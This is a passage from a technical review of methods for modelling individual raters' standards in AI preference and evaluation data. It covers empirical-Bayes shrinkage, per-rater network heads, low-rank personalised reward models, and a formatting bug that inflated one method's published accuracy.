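| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced error by 8.6% relative to the global calibration. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced it by 7.0%, so most of the benefit came from treating raters individually. Shrinkage added a smaller but fairly consistent gain, predicting better than separate lines for 77% of raters.

On PRISM, most of the gain from PEBS came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets, with no individual slopes, gave a gain of 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so it didn't depend on what the responses contained. PEBS was mainly correcting for how strict each rater was. On PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people, the full method gained 9.7%, but shrinking either part alone gave worse predictions than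 the global calibration.

The random split probably overstates the gain a little, because ratings from one conversation can end up in both the fitting data and the test data. The gain fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations, and was 7.6% when the test data were the latest fifth of the ratings. The 5.9% figure is the most relevant for a team that wants to predict an expert's scores on new projects.

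### How many ratings each rater needs

On PRISM, PEBS beat the global calibration once it had five ratings per rater. Fitting a separate line for each rater took about 20 ratings per rater to match it. With around three ratings per rater, PEBS was worse than the global calibration, so Raj recommends using the global calibration for anyone with fewer than five.

The blend's loss at three ratings is a little surprising, because it can't do worse than the group's estimate on average if t and V are correct. Probably either the variance estimates are poor when people have so few ratings, or the assumptions behind them fail. The thresholds also depend on the data. A panel with less noise or bigger differences between raters would need fewer ratings.

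A team can forecast the gain from a pilot before it commits to the full method. If we give everyone the group's estimate, the expected squared error is t. With the blend it is t · V / (t + V), which equals t · (1 − w). The difference is t · w. Raj's formula adds this up for the two parts of the line and averages it over raters:

expected reduction in squared error = t(offset) · w(offset) + t(slope) · w(slope) · variance of r

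In the strictness example, a global model's squared error on a single rating is 325: 100 from differences between raters and 225 from noise. Nine ratings per rater would reduce the squared error by 100 × 0.80 = 80, which lowers the root-mean-square error from 18.0 to 15.7, or by 13%. Because the noise remains, even perfect knowledge of every rater's strictness would only lower the root-mean-square error to 15, so a gain of 8.6% can be a good result.

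The formula predicted a gain of 8.4% on PRISM and 8.8% on PluriHarms, and the gains in matching tests were 8.6% for both. The formula was equally close on two datasets that grouped the ratings by author or by online forum, although one of those had so much data per group that shrinkage had almost no effect. The pilot has to include several ratings from each rater, because t can't be distinguished from noise with only one rating each.

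### Why the predicted preferences stay the same

If the shared model scores proof R above proof P, multiplying both scores by a positive slope and adding the same offset leaves R above P. PEBS therefore predicts the shared model's order of preference for every rater with a positive slope. It can improve a prediction of how many points Ben will give R, but not of whether he will prefer R to P. On PRISM, the global calibration and PEBS both correctly predicted 68.3% of preferences between pairs of responses.

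Chen's case requires a negative slope, which would reverse the shared model's order. Suppose the shared model has learned the majority's preference for completeness and gives P, Q and R scores of −1, 0 and 1. Chen's own slope is −20. If the average slope on a large panel is 8 and Chen's own slope gets weight w, the blended slope is 8 − 28w, which stays positive until w passes about 0.29. Below that weight, the system predicts that Chen prefers R, even though every rating Chen has given is evidence against it.

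Only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero. The others may still have had different standards, because a person can disagree with the shared model about humour or caution and still agree with it overall. A line based on a single score can't represent that. A model with individual preferences can, though such terms added nothing in a test on PRISM described in the next section.

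Rescaling can still change the result when a team combines several people's scores. In the opening example, halving the spacing of Chen's scores put R first in the panel's average. Rescaling can also affect training, since many methods use the size of the difference between two scores as well as its direction. Raj used the calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in one run, and by an average of 12.9 points for a Mistral model over seven runs.

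### Where the method breaks down

PEBS assumes that scores are continuous and that differences between raters follow a normal distribution. MultiPref doesn't meet these assumptions because its preferences are on a five-point scale. The pilot formula predicted a gain of 18.0% on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.5%. With a gap that large, the team can at least see that the model doesn't fit. Raj suggests replacing the normal distribution with one suited to ordinal data. Threshold models such as the graded-response model would be another natural choice.

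The method can also fail with some shared models. Raj trained several language models to score the coherence of responses, then calibrated them. Calibration reduced error by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. Both failing models gave nearly the same score to every response, and a slope fitted to almost constant scores is very unreliable, though Raj doesn't claim to have proved that this caused the failures. When Raj trained the same base models to score verbosity instead, calibration reduced their error on coherence by at least 42%.

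These tests give little evidence about differences between people. The dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, which have real raters, the method improved predictions with all three of the shared models Raj tried. Still, a team should check that the shared model's scores vary before fitting any lines, since the check takes little work.

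### Who gains and who loses

The formula for w minimises the average error over all raters, so it can fail particular people. Here is the typical error after three ratings for raters with different true gaps, again with t = 100 and a noise variance of 225:

| True gap | Group only | Own only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| −10 | 10 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| −20 | 20 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| −30 | 30 | 8.7 | 13.8 |

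The blend is less accurate than a rater's own estimate if the rater's true gap from the group average is more than 16.6 points in either direction. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, that is about one rater in ten. The blend is less accurate than the group's estimate for raters within 5.5 points of the average, about 42% of raters, because the group's estimate already describes them well.

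This distinction changes how to read one of Raj's results. PEBS predicted worse than the global calibration for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28%. Raj attributes this to shrinkage worsening predictions for people with rare, extreme standards. But the global calibration ignores individual differences, so extreme raters should gain most when PEBS replaces it. The 28% are more likely to be fairly typical raters, along with people whose few test ratings happened to favor the global calibration. The harm shrinkage does to unusual raters should show up in the comparison with separate lines, which predicted at least as well as PEBS for 23% of raters.

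A simulation in Efron's chapter shows this drawback. It estimates ten values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 and reduced the error for all nine ordinary values, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Hastie found the same pattern when they simulated 90 attempts for each of the 18 baseball players. Shrinkage was better for 14 players and worse for the two best and the two worst. For Roberto Clemente, the best of them, all 1,000 shrunken estimates were too low. Efron and Hastie note that he could fairly have complained if a club had used such an estimate to set his salary.

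Chen could make the same complaint about partial pooling. Chen may be one of two people on the panel with a well-considered preference for short proofs, and the formula treats that preference as probable noise because few others share it. People from small communities may also have supplied few ratings, in which case the method pulls them further towards the majority, both because their standard is far from the average and because their own ratings get little weight. A lower total error may justify this if the system is meant to predict scores across the whole panel, but not if it is meant to represent each expert.

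### Protecting unusual raters

The direct remedy is to collect more ratings. In the strictness example, 27 ratings raise w to 0.92, and a rater whose true gap is −30 gets an average estimate of −27.7, compared with −17.1 after three ratings.

When more ratings are too expensive, a team can limit how far shrinkage moves any rater's estimate. Efron describes a rule that uses the blended estimate but keeps it within one standard error of the rater's own. After three ratings, the standard error is 8.7 points, so a measured gap of −30 becomes −21.3 instead of −17.1. A gap of −15 becomes −8.6 with or without the limit, because the blend moves it by less than 8.7 points. In the baseball data, the rule raised the prediction for Clemente from 0.294 to 0.334, closer to the true figure of 0.346, and lost only about 10% of the overall gain from shrinkage.

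*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that exceptional cases also reduce the benefit for everyone else. One reason is that a few extreme raters inflate the estimate of t, so the formula shrinks ordinary raters' estimates too little. The paper's estimator moves each individual estimate towards the shared one by at most a fixed amount. With a limit of 8.7, a rater with a gap of −5 would get the group's estimate, and one with a gap of −30 would again get −21.3.

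Another remedy is to shrink raters' estimates towards a better target than the overall average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the choice of target can matter, using Hospital Compare, a US government website that reports how many patients die within 30 days of a heart attack at each hospital. The website's model adjusts for how ill the patients were, then shrinks every hospital's death rate towards one national average. Small hospitals have few patients, so the model reports nearly all of them as average, although earlier research had found that their death rates tend to be higher.

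The researchers fitted several models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. They took 1,302 patients at the 20% of hospitals that had the fewest heart attack cases and compared them to similar patients at the 20% that had the most.

| | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths among similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted, one national target | 23.1% | 21.6% |
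| Predicted, target depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The original model missed most of the difference. Letting the target vary with the number of patients fixed the predictions for small hospitals, even though each still had very little data.

The same idea works for raters. Suppose a third of a panel comes from a field whose members score 12 points below the panel's average, and the rest score 6 points above it. If t is 100 for the whole panel, it is 28 within each group. A rater from the stricter field whose first score is 15 points below the panel's average gets an estimate of −12.3 instead of −4.6. But a rater from that field whose first score equals the panel's average gets −10.7, where the panel-wide method would have given 0. Using the group's average as the target helps typical members of a minority but can be worse for someone who differs from their own group.

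Choosing useful groups is hard. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could replace individual calibration on PRISM. Only gender was detectably related to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Professional background may matter more for expert judgments, as it did for the pure and applied mathematicians in Inglis and colleagues' study. A system can also learn the groups from the ratings. P-GenRM, which assigns people to learned prototypes, reduced the error on held-out PRISM conversations by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for PEBS. However, P-GenRM needs more computation for each prediction, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the grouping.

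Teams can also easily find group differences that aren't there. *Who and What?* (2026) fits a regression of annotators' ratings with and without a term for each annotator's personal rating level. Without the term, Hispanic or Latino annotators appear to rate 0.41 points lower than the reference group, with a standard error of 0.08. Adding it hardly changes the estimate but raises the standard error to 0.28, so the difference could easily be chance. The simpler regression treats many ratings from one person as if they came from many people. A team deciding whether to give a group its own target should therefore consider how many raters the group has rather than how many ratings.

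George and colleagues' test can also be used to audit the result. Nobody can check a prediction about one hospital with three patients, but the predictions for hundreds of small hospitals should add up to the right total. Suppose a team holds back two ratings from each of 50 raters in the stricter field and predicts them from three earlier ratings, with the panel's average as the target. The predictions will be about 5 points too high on average, with a standard error of 1.7, so the audit would probably detect the problem. The team has to keep the sign of each error, because errors in one direction reveal a wrong target.

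### Calibrating a judge on several rubrics

Partial pooling can also connect different scoring tasks. A language-model judge may be too strict when it grades accuracy and too lenient when it grades tone, and a team may have only a handful of human scores for a new rubric. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a hierarchical model for this situation. For each rubric, it fits

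reference score = intercept + slope × judge's score

to anchors, which are items that have both a score from the judge and a trusted reference score. The model treats the intercepts and slopes of all the rubrics as draws from shared distributions. A new rubric with five anchors can then borrow from the others, just as a rater with five ratings borrows from the panel.

A slope near zero is also a warning, because it means that the judge's scores carry almost no information about the reference scores, and rescaling cannot fix that. Morandi recommends alerting the team when the probability that the slope is below 0.3 exceeds 5%, so that they can examine the judge's prompt.

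Pooling can prevent this alert from triggering on a new rubric, just when it is most useful. Suppose the slopes on earlier rubrics averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and five anchors on the new rubric give a slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. The weight on the new estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the blended slope is 0.74 and the alert stays off. Based on the anchors alone, the probability of a slope below 0.3 would be 63%. It would be safer to look at both estimates and collect more anchors when the estimates disagree.

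Morandi's experiment used a single rubric, so it doesn't test the pooling. It compared the linear correction with a neural network that can learn curved relationships. On a scale from 1 to 5, the linear method's average error was 0.356 with 100 anchors and 0.359 with 1,500, so the extra labels didn't help. The network's error fell from 0.340 to 0.320. Morandi created a synthetic judge by distorting GPT-4's ratings, which also served as the reference, and deliberately included a curve that no straight line could correct. The result illustrates that a linear correction stops improving once it has found the best line. It doesn't show how often real judges need a more flexible correction. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), a later paper on calibrating judges, still lists fitting one calibration across different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

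## Training one network with parts for each rater

PEBS can adjust how many points it predicts for Chen, but it can only rank solutions in the order of one shared score or in the reverse order. Suppose Chen likes short, original proofs while Ana likes complete ones. To predict both raters' scores, a model has to take the proofs as input and learn how much each rater values qualities like these. The usual approach is to train one neural network on everyone's ratings, with a small part of the network specific to each rater.

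### What a rater's part can represent

A larger part can represent a more unusual standard, but it needs more ratings. The counts below for offsets and output layers come from the three-verdict classifiers that Ren, Mitchell and Roughan built on the language model BERT in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). The embedding size is a typical choice.

| Part for each rater | Numbers fitted per rater | What it can represent |
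|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | One standard for everyone |
| Offset | 3 | A habit of giving some verdicts more often than others do |
| Embedding | perhaps 8 to 64 | A position on a few scales along which raters differ |
| Output layer, or head | 771 | The rater's own weighting of features that the network learned from everyone |
| Separate network | about 110 million | Almost any standard, including features that only this rater cares about |

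In the opening example, adding an offset for each rater cuts the global model's root-mean-square error from 17 points to 11.5. The model then predicts 50 for all of Ana's scores, 80 for Ben's and 60 for Chen's, but it still predicts that nobody prefers one proof to another. With a separate head for each rater, the model can multiply completeness by 10 for Ana and Ben and by −20 for Chen, which fits all nine scores.

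An embedding is a short list of numbers that describes a rater. The network takes it as input together with the solution and learns from all the raters how each number should affect its output. If one number comes to measure how much a rater values brevity, a few ratings can be enough to estimate that number for a new rater. But the network can only learn this if the raters in its training data differ in how much they value brevity.

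Heads allow more freedom. The shared layers turn a text into a list of features (256 in Ren and colleagues' model), and each head has its own weight for every feature and verdict. But a head can't use information that the shared layers leave out. If only Chen cares about the length of the bibliography, that feature helps predict just one rater out of many, and the shared layers may never extract it. A separate network for Chen could extract it, but would have to learn everything else about judging proofs from Chen's ratings alone.

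### Where the designs came from

Ren and colleagues adapted their rater parts from the crowd layer, which Rodrigues and Pereira introduced in 2018. A crowd layer sits on top of an ordinary classifier and converts the classifier's prediction into each rater's likely label. It is a neural version of the confusion matrix, trained together with the classifier. After training, developers can remove the layer and use the classifier's own predictions. The original crowd layer therefore treats each rater's labels as distortions of a shared answer, as Dawid–Skene does. It can learn that a rater often labels a proof "valid" when the answer is "minor gap", but not that the rater does this only for short proofs.

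In 2022, Davani and colleagues proposed three designs that learn each rater's labels instead of a single shared answer. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes all three. The ensemble trains a separate model for each rater and combines the predictions. The multi-label design has a single output layer that produces one label per rater. The multi-task design has shared layers and a separate head for each rater. When a rater hasn't labelled a text, training skips that rater's head but still updates the shared layers from the other raters' labels, so the network can use data in which each person has rated only some of the solutions.

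### Twenty-three raters and 35,000 tweets

Ren and colleagues tested offsets and heads on 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for moral content. For each of five moral foundations, such as care and fairness, a rater marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither. Most tweets had three or four raters. Each rater labelled about 5,600 tweets on average, far more than members of most expert panels could, although a few raters did much of the labelling.

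The researchers trained on some tweets and predicted how the same raters had labelled others. They measured macro F1, which combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many true cases it finds, and gives each class equal weight. Out of 100, the model with no rater part averaged 62.6, the model with offsets 66.8 and the model with separate heads 72.8. The table shows how many points each kind of rater part added to the first model's score:

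| Foundation | No rater part | Gain with offsets | Gain with separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |

The offsets added only 69 numbers to the whole model but gave about 40% of the total gain. A team may not need to train them, because Ren and colleagues got results about as good with a simple calculation of how often each rater used each label relative to the others.

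Separate heads added another six points, which is good evidence that the raters differed in more than how readily they used each label. The gain over the model with no rater part was largest for authority and purity, two of the three foundations on which the raters agreed least. The learned offsets also varied with the question, so a single strictness setting per person would not have been enough. For example, two raters who had labelled similar tweets both leaned towards "vice" on care, but on fairness one gave fewer virtue labels than usual and the other gave more.

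However, some of the gain may come from how the work was divided. The tweets covered seven topics, and different groups of raters labelled different material. A rater's identity is therefore also a clue to the topic, so a head could learn that a label is common in that topic rather than that its rater favours it. A team could check this by comparing the models on one topic at a time, or by swapping the heads of two raters who labelled the same tweets.

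### Why averaging the predicted raters did worse

Ren and colleagues also tried to predict one aggregate label per tweet. They ran all 23 rater parts on each tweet, averaged the probabilities and chose the most likely label. They compared this with an ordinary BERT classifier trained directly on aggregate labels. The model with offsets did about as well as this classifier, but the model with separate heads did substantially worse, even though it was the best at predicting individual raters' labels.

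Ren and colleagues blame the gaps in the data. Each head learned only from tweets that its rater had seen. On a tweet about an unfamiliar topic, the head must weigh combinations of features that were absent from its training, and its output may be close to a guess. Suppose there are two possible labels. Four heads were trained on the topic and give the right label a probability of 0.8, while the other 19 give it 0.4 on average. The overall average is 0.47, so the wrong label wins.

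Offsets avoid this problem because every rater's prediction starts from the same shared scores. Ren and colleagues also penalised offsets that didn't average to zero across the raters, so the offsets largely cancel out when the model averages all 23 predictions, and the result is close to the shared prediction.

A second reason is probably that only three to eight people labelled each tweet, so the aggregate label depends on which people they were. Even if all 23 heads were perfect, their average would predict the opinion of a larger panel than the one that labelled the tweet.

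In *More Similar than Dissimilar*, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) found the same pattern in speech. They trained a network with one head for each of 1,998 people who had rated the emotion in podcast clips. They scored its predictions with the concordance correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings are identical and falls if they differ in ordering, level or spread. For how energetic a speaker sounded, averaging only the heads of the people who had rated a clip gave 0.658 against those people's average rating. Averaging all 1,998 heads gave 0.588, slightly below the 0.599 of a model trained only on average ratings.

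A team that wants a panel's average score should average the outputs of the heads for that panel's members, provided each member has rated similar solutions. If the team just wants one score and doesn't care whose standards it reflects, a global model is simpler and seems to do at least as well as averaging every head.

### When each rater has supplied few ratings

Most experts will never label thousands of solutions. Zhang and Çöltekin tested separate heads with far fewer labels, using hate speech data from about 2,300 raters with an average of ten training labels each. The heads reached an F1 of 0.61 on individual labels, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on majority votes. A model that took a list of each rater's demographic attributes as input reached 0.69. Zhang and Çöltekin's own method, which also learns to place raters who label alike near each other, reached 0.73.

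This seems to conflict with Raj's finding that demographic groups hardly explained raters' offsets on PRISM. The difference in tasks may be the reason, but the attributes may also have partly served to identify individual raters. The hate speech data recorded seven attributes per person, including age, education, race and political ideology, so few people may share the same full combination, and nearly all the raters appeared in both the training and the test data. Ren and colleagues cite later work by Orlikowski and others, which found that gains from rater attributes often come from learning individual behaviour in this way. Testing on people who weren't in the training data would show how much the attributes themselves contribute.

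Ordinary regularisation doesn't fully solve the problem of raters with few ratings, because it pulls a head's weights towards zero rather than towards the average rater's weights, as partial pooling would. A rater with five ratings then gets an uninformative head instead of the group's standard. Developers can fix this by writing each head as a shared part plus a personal deviation and penalising only large deviations.

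### Grouping raters who agree

Another option is to give each group of similar raters its own part of the network, so that its members pool their data. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) formed such groups automatically for sentiment, emotion and hate speech labels, mostly in African languages. Their method measures how well each pair of raters agrees on the texts they share and clusters raters who agree. It then takes the majority label within each cluster and trains on the clusters as if each were a single rater. Most datasets had three clusters, and one had five.

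The table gives the macro F1 averaged over the fifteen datasets that had enough raters for clustering to make sense. A model trained on majority votes averaged 53.

| | One part per rater | One part per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 52 | 61 |
| Shared network with separate heads | 57 | 64 |

Clustered networks beat individual networks on 11 of the 15 datasets and the majority-vote model also on 11. Belay and colleagues say individual networks did worse because some raters labelled much more data than others. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 raters had labelled 46% of the posts and another only 4%. Individual networks scored 24 on that dataset, and clustered networks scored 51.

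Part of the clustered networks' average lead over majority voting comes from three datasets on which the majority-vote model's training probably failed. Its score on each almost exactly matches the score from always answering with the most common label. Without these three, clustered networks win on 8 of 12 datasets, and their average lead shrinks from about nine points to four.

Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label, so their results show that clustering can help predict a consensus, but not that a cluster captures how any individual member judges. Agreement on labels is also a poor measure of shared standards when raters differ in strictness. Grouping raters by their verdicts could easily separate Ana and Ben, even though they rank the proofs identically. Clustering on correlations between scores would keep them together.

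### Borrowing a similar rater's head

A new rater may not need a new head if the network already has heads for many people. Tavernor and Mower Provost trained their network on podcasts and then applied it to people who had rated other recordings. For each new person, they ran all 1,998 heads on the clips that person had already rated and chose the head that predicted the ratings best. They then used that head on new clips without further training.

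The table shows concordance with individual ratings on two of their datasets. Energy is how active the speaker sounded, and positivity is how pleasant the emotion was.

| Method | MSP-Improv, energy | MuSE, energy | MSP-Improv, positivity | MuSE, positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching head | 0.415 | 0.367 | 0.329 | 0.458 |
| Random head | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| Average of all heads | 0.369 | 0.293 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
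| Global model retrained on the new data | 0.360 | 0.248 | 0.397 | 0.410 |

Compared with averaging all the heads, matching helped a lot with energy and little or not at all with positivity. About 15 to 20 ratings per person were enough to find a good match. The choice of head was also fairly stable. Over 30 runs with different training seeds and data splits, it varied about as much as a random pick among five to seven heads would.

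The matched raters may be alike partly in how strict they are, because concordance is higher when the level of the ratings is right. The method also needs a large pool of earlier raters, since a journal with six editors is unlikely to have one who resembles a new seventh editor.

### Predicting whether experts will disagree

A natural use of rater-specific predictions is to find solutions on which experts will disagree. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Will Annotators Disagree?* with four people who had labelled arguments with the human values behind them, such as achievement or personal security. They predicted each person's labels and flagged an argument whenever the predictions differed.

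Separate networks had an F1 of 0.36 at finding disagreements, one network with the rater's identity as an input had 0.32, and one with a separate head for each rater had 0.25. All three did worse than random guessing, which had 0.51. A classifier trained on whether the four raters had disagreed reached 0.70, but the researchers had balanced its training data with paraphrased examples, which may account for some of its lead.

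The heads detected only 22% of the disagreements. Shared layers probably make this worse by producing similar predictions for all the raters. If a model for each rater misses many of the unusual labels, the predictions will match even when the raters disagree. A team that wants to know which proofs need a second opinion should therefore train a model to predict disagreement directly.

### Learning from pairwise preferences

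Developers of AI systems often ask people which of two responses they prefer instead of asking for scores. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If proof R has a reward of 1 and proof P has a reward of 0, the model predicts that a rater will choose R over P 73% of the time. Adding 30 to both rewards does not change this probability, so pairwise data contain no information about strictness. Multiplying both rewards by two raises the probability to 88%, so a larger scale describes a rater who chooses more consistently.

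Offsets affect comparisons between studies. On PRISM, they accounted for most of the benefit of calibrating scores for each person. Pairwise choices remove offsets, so a personal model can improve predictions of those choices only by capturing differences in what people value.

Giving each rater a separate reward function would take too much data. The language model in the next study describes each response with 4,096 numbers, and every rater would need a weight for each of them. Low-rank reward models instead learn a few directions that all the raters share, such as a direction for completeness and one for originality. A rater's reward is a weighted sum:

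reward for rater u = w₁ × score on direction 1 + … + w_K × score on direction K

With eight directions, the model fits eight weights per rater. These weights are a kind of embedding, but they affect the reward only through a weighted sum.

Suppose R is two points higher than P on completeness and one point lower on originality. Ana and Ben both have weights of 1 on completeness and 0.5 on originality. The difference in reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so each should choose R 82% of the time. Chen's weights are −1 and 0.5, so the difference is −2.5 and Chen should choose R 8% of the time.

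LoRe, a low-rank method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025, requires the weights to be positive or zero and add up to 1, so it can't give Chen a weight of −1 on completeness. To represent both Ana and Chen, it needs a second direction that rewards incompleteness.

### Separating shared from personal preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights and split each person's weights in two:

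rater's weights = population weights + personal deviation

In the example, the average weights are 0.33 on completeness and 0.5 on originality. Chen deviates from the average by −1.33 on completeness, Ana and Ben each deviate by 0.67, and nobody deviates on originality. Training penalises large deviations, which pulls each rater's weights towards the average, much as partial pooling does. If we set all the deviations to zero after training and the predictions get no worse, the personal parts weren't contributing anything.

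The researchers ran this test on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose between AI responses. They used data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model they started from. The entire gain came from the shared part, since removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0019.

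The researchers checked whether the test might have hidden a real effect. The penalty on deviations could have been too strong, but the result was the same at nine strengths, including no penalty. Some people might have had too few comparisons, but the 37 people with at least 250 gained nothing either. For 60 people outside the training data, they kept the shared directions fixed and fitted only the personal deviations. This lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five comparisons per person and by 0.5 points with 50.

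On PRISM, the direction fitted to each person predicted that person's choices no better than the direction fitted to another person chosen at random. The population direction still helped, with an accuracy of 63% compared with 59% for the pretrained model.

### What the planted preferences can rule out

A result like this could mean that people's preferences hardly differ, or that the method can't find the differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on preferences they had created themselves.

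First, they invented 60 raters who liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. The invented raters disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the pairs. A single direction for everyone predicted 52% of the held-out choices, and a rater's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, another rater's direction did 40 points worse than the rater's own, while the difference on the real data was about zero.

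Next, they planted preferences in PRISM's real responses. They divided people into two groups with opposite tastes along a chosen direction and altered the numerical descriptions of the responses to match. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without a planted preference to 83% with one. Personal directions reached 88%, while a global direction reached 57%. PRISM's small number of comparisons per person is therefore enough to detect at least some personal preferences.

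The planted preferences were very strong, though. The weaker of the two strengths tested was half the typical length of the difference between two responses. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would normally account for about 1/64 of that length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times larger. Real differences aren't spread evenly, but the comparison suggests that a much weaker preference could have gone undetected. The planted choices also lacked the mistakes and changes of mind of real people.

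The controls are also limited because the planted preferences were linear in the descriptions that the model reads, so a linear model could represent them perfectly. Real people might weigh brevity differently in casual chat than in medical advice. The descriptions also came from a frozen reward model trained to predict preferences in general, so they may lack features on which people differ. Ren and colleagues, who found large gains, retrained their language model along with the rater parts.

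Eldagla and colleagues accept most of these limits and claim only that they found no reliable benefit with this method, data and representation. Their result still gives a team with a similar reward model and a few hundred comparisons per person reason not to assume that personal weights will help. Asking people to repeat some of their choices would show how much stable disagreement there is between them.

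### A formatting error in the LoRe results

Eldagla and colleagues also found why LoRe had seemed much more accurate than their replication. The released code stored the preferred response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could use the brackets to identify the rejected response. Because the held-out data had the same flaw, testing on new examples didn't expose it.

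Accuracy was about 98% with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report, based on private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the error had affected the published numbers. They also corrected a second mistake, in which the code used a column from an internal layer of the network as the reward direction.

LoRe also overfitted. On Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model with one shared direction and got worse as the researchers added more directions.

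An accuracy of 98% should have raised suspicion in any case, because people contradict themselves too often for a model to predict nearly all their choices. An easy safeguard is to train a classifier on formatting alone, such as brackets, length and line breaks, and check that it does no better than chance.

### Studies that report gains from personal rewards

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, report that personal rewards help. Their method, VRF, estimates a person's tastes from some of their earlier choices, along with how uncertain that estimate is. It then compares the estimate with a set of shared preference styles to set how much each style counts for that person. Training gives less influence to predictions on which the styles disagree.

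The table shows the share of pairwise choices each method predicted correctly for PersonalLLM's simulated users. The experimenter can set how diverse these users are, and these results are for the most diverse setting.

| Method | PRISM | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry reward | 60.1% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 59.2% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 89.0% |
| VRF | 61.8% | 95.3% |

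VRF's advantage over the shared reward on PersonalLLM grew from 1.9 points when the simulated users were similar to 4.9 when they were most diverse, as one would expect if VRF learned real differences between users. But the earlier personal methods did worse than the shared reward in that setting, as did PReF, another low-rank method. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users, while the shared reward predicted about 90% for both. LoRe's 60.0% on PRISM is much closer to the corrected figure of about 59% than to the original 98%.

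On PRISM, which has data from real people, VRF's lead was 1.7 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from personal weights, because VRF also trains differently. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's special loss function with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's accuracy. They also found that VRF's lead over PAL was largest when each new person had supplied only one earlier choice. One choice gives very little information about a person, so part of the lead may come from a better shared model, although the lack of data may also have reduced PAL's accuracy more.

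Eldagla and colleagues' test would help to settle this. If VRF still scored 61.8% when everyone had the same average weights, the gain would come from the shared part. A drop to 60% would be good evidence of personal preferences that Reward Basis Decomposition had missed. Until someone runs that test, the 1.7-point gain is weak evidence that personal weights are worthwhile on PRISM.

Results from other studies are also mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites two studies in which personal methods outperformed shared models and one, by Rezk and colleagues (2025), in which shared models often matched or beat personal methods.

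### When diversity among raters helps

Kang offers a theory of when personal rewards should be easy to learn. It uses the same low-rank model, in which raters share a set of features but weight them differently. In this theory, learning is fast when the raters' weights together cover every direction of the features that could change which response is best for someone.

Suppose every rater gives completeness twice the weight of originality. Their choices then reveal only the combined quantity 2 × completeness + originality, so the model can predict these raters' choices perfectly without learning to tell the two features apart. If Chen joins and weights the features differently, the model can use Chen's choices to tell them apart. An unusual rater can therefore improve the shared part of the network as well as that rater's own part.

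Kang proves that, under this condition, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate loses only a limited total amount of reward, however long it runs. Without the condition, the worst-case loss keeps growing with the logarithm of time. In simulations with ten users, the learner made most of its mistakes early. All the simulated cases satisfied the condition, so they don't show what happens when it fails.

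Kang's theory also seems to prove less than intended. Kang assumes that each user's best response beats the second best by at least some fixed margin in every world the learner considers possible. Two worlds with nearly the same rewards must then have the same best response for each user, so the diversity condition appears to hold automatically. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset doesn't include the condition. The result is more useful for thinking about panels than for testing whether a particular panel meets the condition.

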